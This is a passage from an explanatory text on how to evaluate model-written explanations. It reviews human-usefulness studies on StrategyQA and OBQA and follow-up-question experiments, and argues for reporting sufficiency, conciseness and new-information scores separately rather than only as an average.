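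Alternatively, BERT may have learned to recognise how explanations of right and wrong options are usually worded. It reached 94.5% accuracy with ECQA's human-written explanations, even though the raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of them. Some of these explanations only state that an option is incorrect. The study therefore shows that ratings can fail to predict how useful explanations are to a classifier, but a person might still learn more from better-rated explanations.

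Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested people directly. Participants answered a question, read a model's explanation of its own answer, and then answered again. An explanation counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, the result was "unsure". Five people answered each question, and the majority decided. On the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, the results were:

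| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| T5-3B | 56.7% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| T5-Large | 67.0% | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |

The most accurate model wrote the least useful explanations. On a second dataset, OBQA, 15.3% of all explanations were useful and 54.9% were not.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. "Unsure" includes good explanations of things people already knew, such as that gorillas don't fight pandas because they live on different continents. "Not useful" includes explanations that argued well for a model's wrong answer. With only two possible answers, someone who guesses again after a wrong guess will be right half the time. A second group that answered twice without reading any explanations would have shown how many of the "useful" cases were due to luck.

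BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference, was again almost unrelated to usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.04 on StrategyQA and 0.06 on OBQA. Six qualities, including conciseness and new information, were together associated with greater usefulness, but no single quality or pair of qualities was enough to predict it.

The study's follow-up questions are its most valuable part. One original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The follow-up is whether the Kremlin is the bigger of the two. Someone who has learned the areas can answer "no", but someone who has only picked up the first answer, "yes", may get it wrong. People generally did better on such questions after reading useful explanations, while explanations that weren't useful sometimes misled them. Follow-up questions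 are a good defence against answer leakage because a leaked answer doesn't help with a different question. For Sam's milk, one could ask about the kitchen with the broken refrigerator and the cold cellar.

Hong and Roth used follow-up questions to compare different kinds of explanation, with GPT-5-mini as the reader. It had to predict how one of three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. They measured how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions:

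| Kind of explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential parts of the passage, in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Raters usually judge explanations written after the answer, and these helped little. Fluent prose helped even less than a plain quotation, perhaps because condensing the evidence into one readable sentence removed details the reader needed.

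The reasoning had the advantage of detail, some of which answered the second question directly. In one example, it pointed out that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which settles a question about when that office was founded. Much of the information was also general, since reasoning by Llama 3 raised correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by 18.2 on average for the other two models. The reader was a language model, which reads every word. Long reasoning might bore people into skipping parts, so we don't know whether they would learn as much from it.

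### Reporting the results

An average over the three criteria can hide what matters most about a system. Suppose two systems each write 100 explanations, all of them true:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 90 | 50 |
| Concise | 50 | 90 |
| New information | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |
| Both sufficient and concise | 45 | 42 |

System A's explanations mostly give enough evidence but are wordy, while half of System B's are too weak to support the answer. The two systems have identical averages, so readers can see this difference only in the separate scores. The difference matters because an editor can often fix a wordy explanation with a few cuts but has to rewrite one that lacks evidence.

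It makes sense to check factuality first, because a false statement can be new, concise and very convincing. The next step is to set a minimum standard for sufficiency, for example that most raters judge the evidence adequate. Researchers should choose this threshold before seeing the results, then check whether slightly higher or lower ones change the ranking of systems. They can report new information in its own column without a threshold, since many good explanations of inference problems need no outside facts.

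Conciseness should count only for explanations that pass the sufficiency threshold, because an explanation can easily be concise without giving any evidence. In the example, 45 of System A's 90 sufficient explanations are concise (50%), compared with 42 of System B's 50 (84%). Rubrik's Cube uses the opposite order, assessing conciseness before sufficiency.

Even comparing 50% with 84% may be unfair, because System B may have passed mainly on easy questions, which take fewer words to explain. The solution is to compare conciseness only on questions where both systems gave a sufficient explanation, and to report how many such questions there were.

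There is also a reasonable case for a single combined score. A developer who has to choose one system, or train a model with a reward, eventually needs one number. Separate scores let researchers emphasise whichever one makes their system look best. People can also agree more about overall quality than about some of its parts, as ACORN's raters did.

The weights are hard to choose. In the example, System A wins by 75 to 65 if sufficiency counts double, and System B wins by the same margin if conciseness counts double. Learning the weights from human ratings doesn't solve this problem. When Brassard and colleagues trained a model to predict the overall rating from the other ratings, new information accounted for 58% of the importance, factuality for 20% and unnecessary information for 9%. Which answer the explanation supported accounted for only 2%. But they asked raters how much new information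 there was to support the answer, so that rating partly measured sufficiency. It would therefore be a mistake to use 58% as the weight for unfamiliar words or facts.

A combined score is therefore best reported alongside the separate scores, with weights that the researchers fixed in advance for a stated purpose. If they also publish the individual ratings, readers with other purposes can apply their own weights.
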